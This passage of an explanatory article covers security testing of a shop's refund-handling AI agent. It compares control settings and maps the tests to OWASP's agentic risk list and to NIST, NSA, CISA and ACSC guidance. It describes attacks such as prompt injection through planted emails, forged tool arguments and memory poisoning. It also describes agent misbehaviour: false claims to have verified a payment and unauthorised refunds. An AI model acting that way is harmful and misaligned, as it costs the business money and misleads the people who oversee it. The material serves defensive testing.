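| Strict | 99 of 100 | 270 of 300 | 50 |
| Moderate | 97 of 100 | 297 of 300 | 5 |

The difference of two attacks could easily be due to chance, but the difference of 27 tickets is too large to be. If a successful attack can take no more than the price of one order, the moderate setting is probably better. If the tool can delete the customer database, the shop might accept 50 interruptions a day or remove the tool.

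The same arithmetic applies to legitimate work. If a control blocks none of 300 legitimate tickets in a test, it could still block up to 1% of legitimate tickets in practice, or five a day. The shop should count a ticket as completed only if the right customer received the right amount. It should record refunds that the policy sends to a person in a separate column, with the waiting time, because the control is working as intended but the customer still has to wait.

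### How the tests compare with the OWASP list

The best-known list of agent risks is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP (2025) released it on 9 December, after work by more than 100 experts. The list is voluntary. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads it, gives an example and an explanation for each entry.

| Entry | What the tests here cover |
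|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted emails with a real model |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Forged argument, blocked destination |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Agent's credential used outside its program, permission withdrawn during a run |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Changed tool definition |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Shell that tries to avoid the gateway or send data out |
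| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted emails, but not text that stays in memory for later runs |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Not covered; the shop has one agent |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Not covered, except that separate budgets limit one kind |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Comparison of the agent's report with the payment records |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Scripted requests that ignore the agent's instructions |

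Nearly all of these risks cause harm through tool calls, although several begin with text in a model call. The token budget test fits better under Unbounded Consumption, an entry in OWASP's older list for applications that use language models. A company that tested only against the agent list could pass and still have no limit on its spending on model calls.

The list also shows which tests the shop would need to add if its agent changed. If the agent kept notes about customers between tickets, the tester should plant a false note in one run and check whether it affects a refund in the next. If the shop added a second agent, the tester should also send a forged message between the two.

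Sotiropoulos's example for ASI09 is a finance worker who approves a fraudulent payment because of an agent's false claim to have verified the policy requirements. The shop can test its approval screen with a similar claim, which the manager should reject.

### What government guidance asks for

The six agencies word their guidance as recommendations. Some of it is stricter than the shop's design. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to require human approval before high-impact actions. The shop would have to argue that an automatic refund of up to 100 euros is low-risk, which is easier because it also limits total refunds per day.

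*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. They mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. The document uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as an executive order from September 2026 requires of US agencies.

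The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems test controls before deployment. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they advise using AI testers only where an action outside the test couldn't harm critical systems. Before restarting agents after an incident, an operator should confirm that monitoring, logging, network allowlists and shutdown all work. The shop can use its acceptance tests for much of this, plus one that stops an agent mid-run. It should repeat the tests after any change to the model, tools, rules, gateways or network.

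National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a narrow definition of an incident, which covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. An unauthorised payment that a shop's agent made on its own could fall under this definition, but a refund caused by an instruction in a customer's email would not. The shop loses the same amount in both cases, so its own incident plan should cover both.

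NIST's work on controls specifically for agents is less advanced. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but the only outline available for download covers predictive AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) provides a draft vocabulary for attacks and defences, but not a set of tests. NIST (2026) set 18 December as the deadline for comments on the draft.

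NIST has also published ten principles for agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they call for temporary access, deterministic access decisions and records that an agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and a detailed practice guide is still to come.

The main recommendations apply to the two kinds of call as follows:

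| Source | Model calls | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| ASD's ACSC | Limits on resource use, short-lived credentials | A permission check at each call, approved tools and versions, human approval for high-impact actions |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Attention to model use that nobody monitors | Least privilege, network access through a monitored gateway |
| NIST's identity principles | A separate identity for each agent | Temporary access, deterministic decisions, records the agent can't alter |

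None of these documents binds the shop by itself, though a customer or insurer could require compliance in a contract. Following the voluntary practices doesn't replace any legal duty to report an incident.
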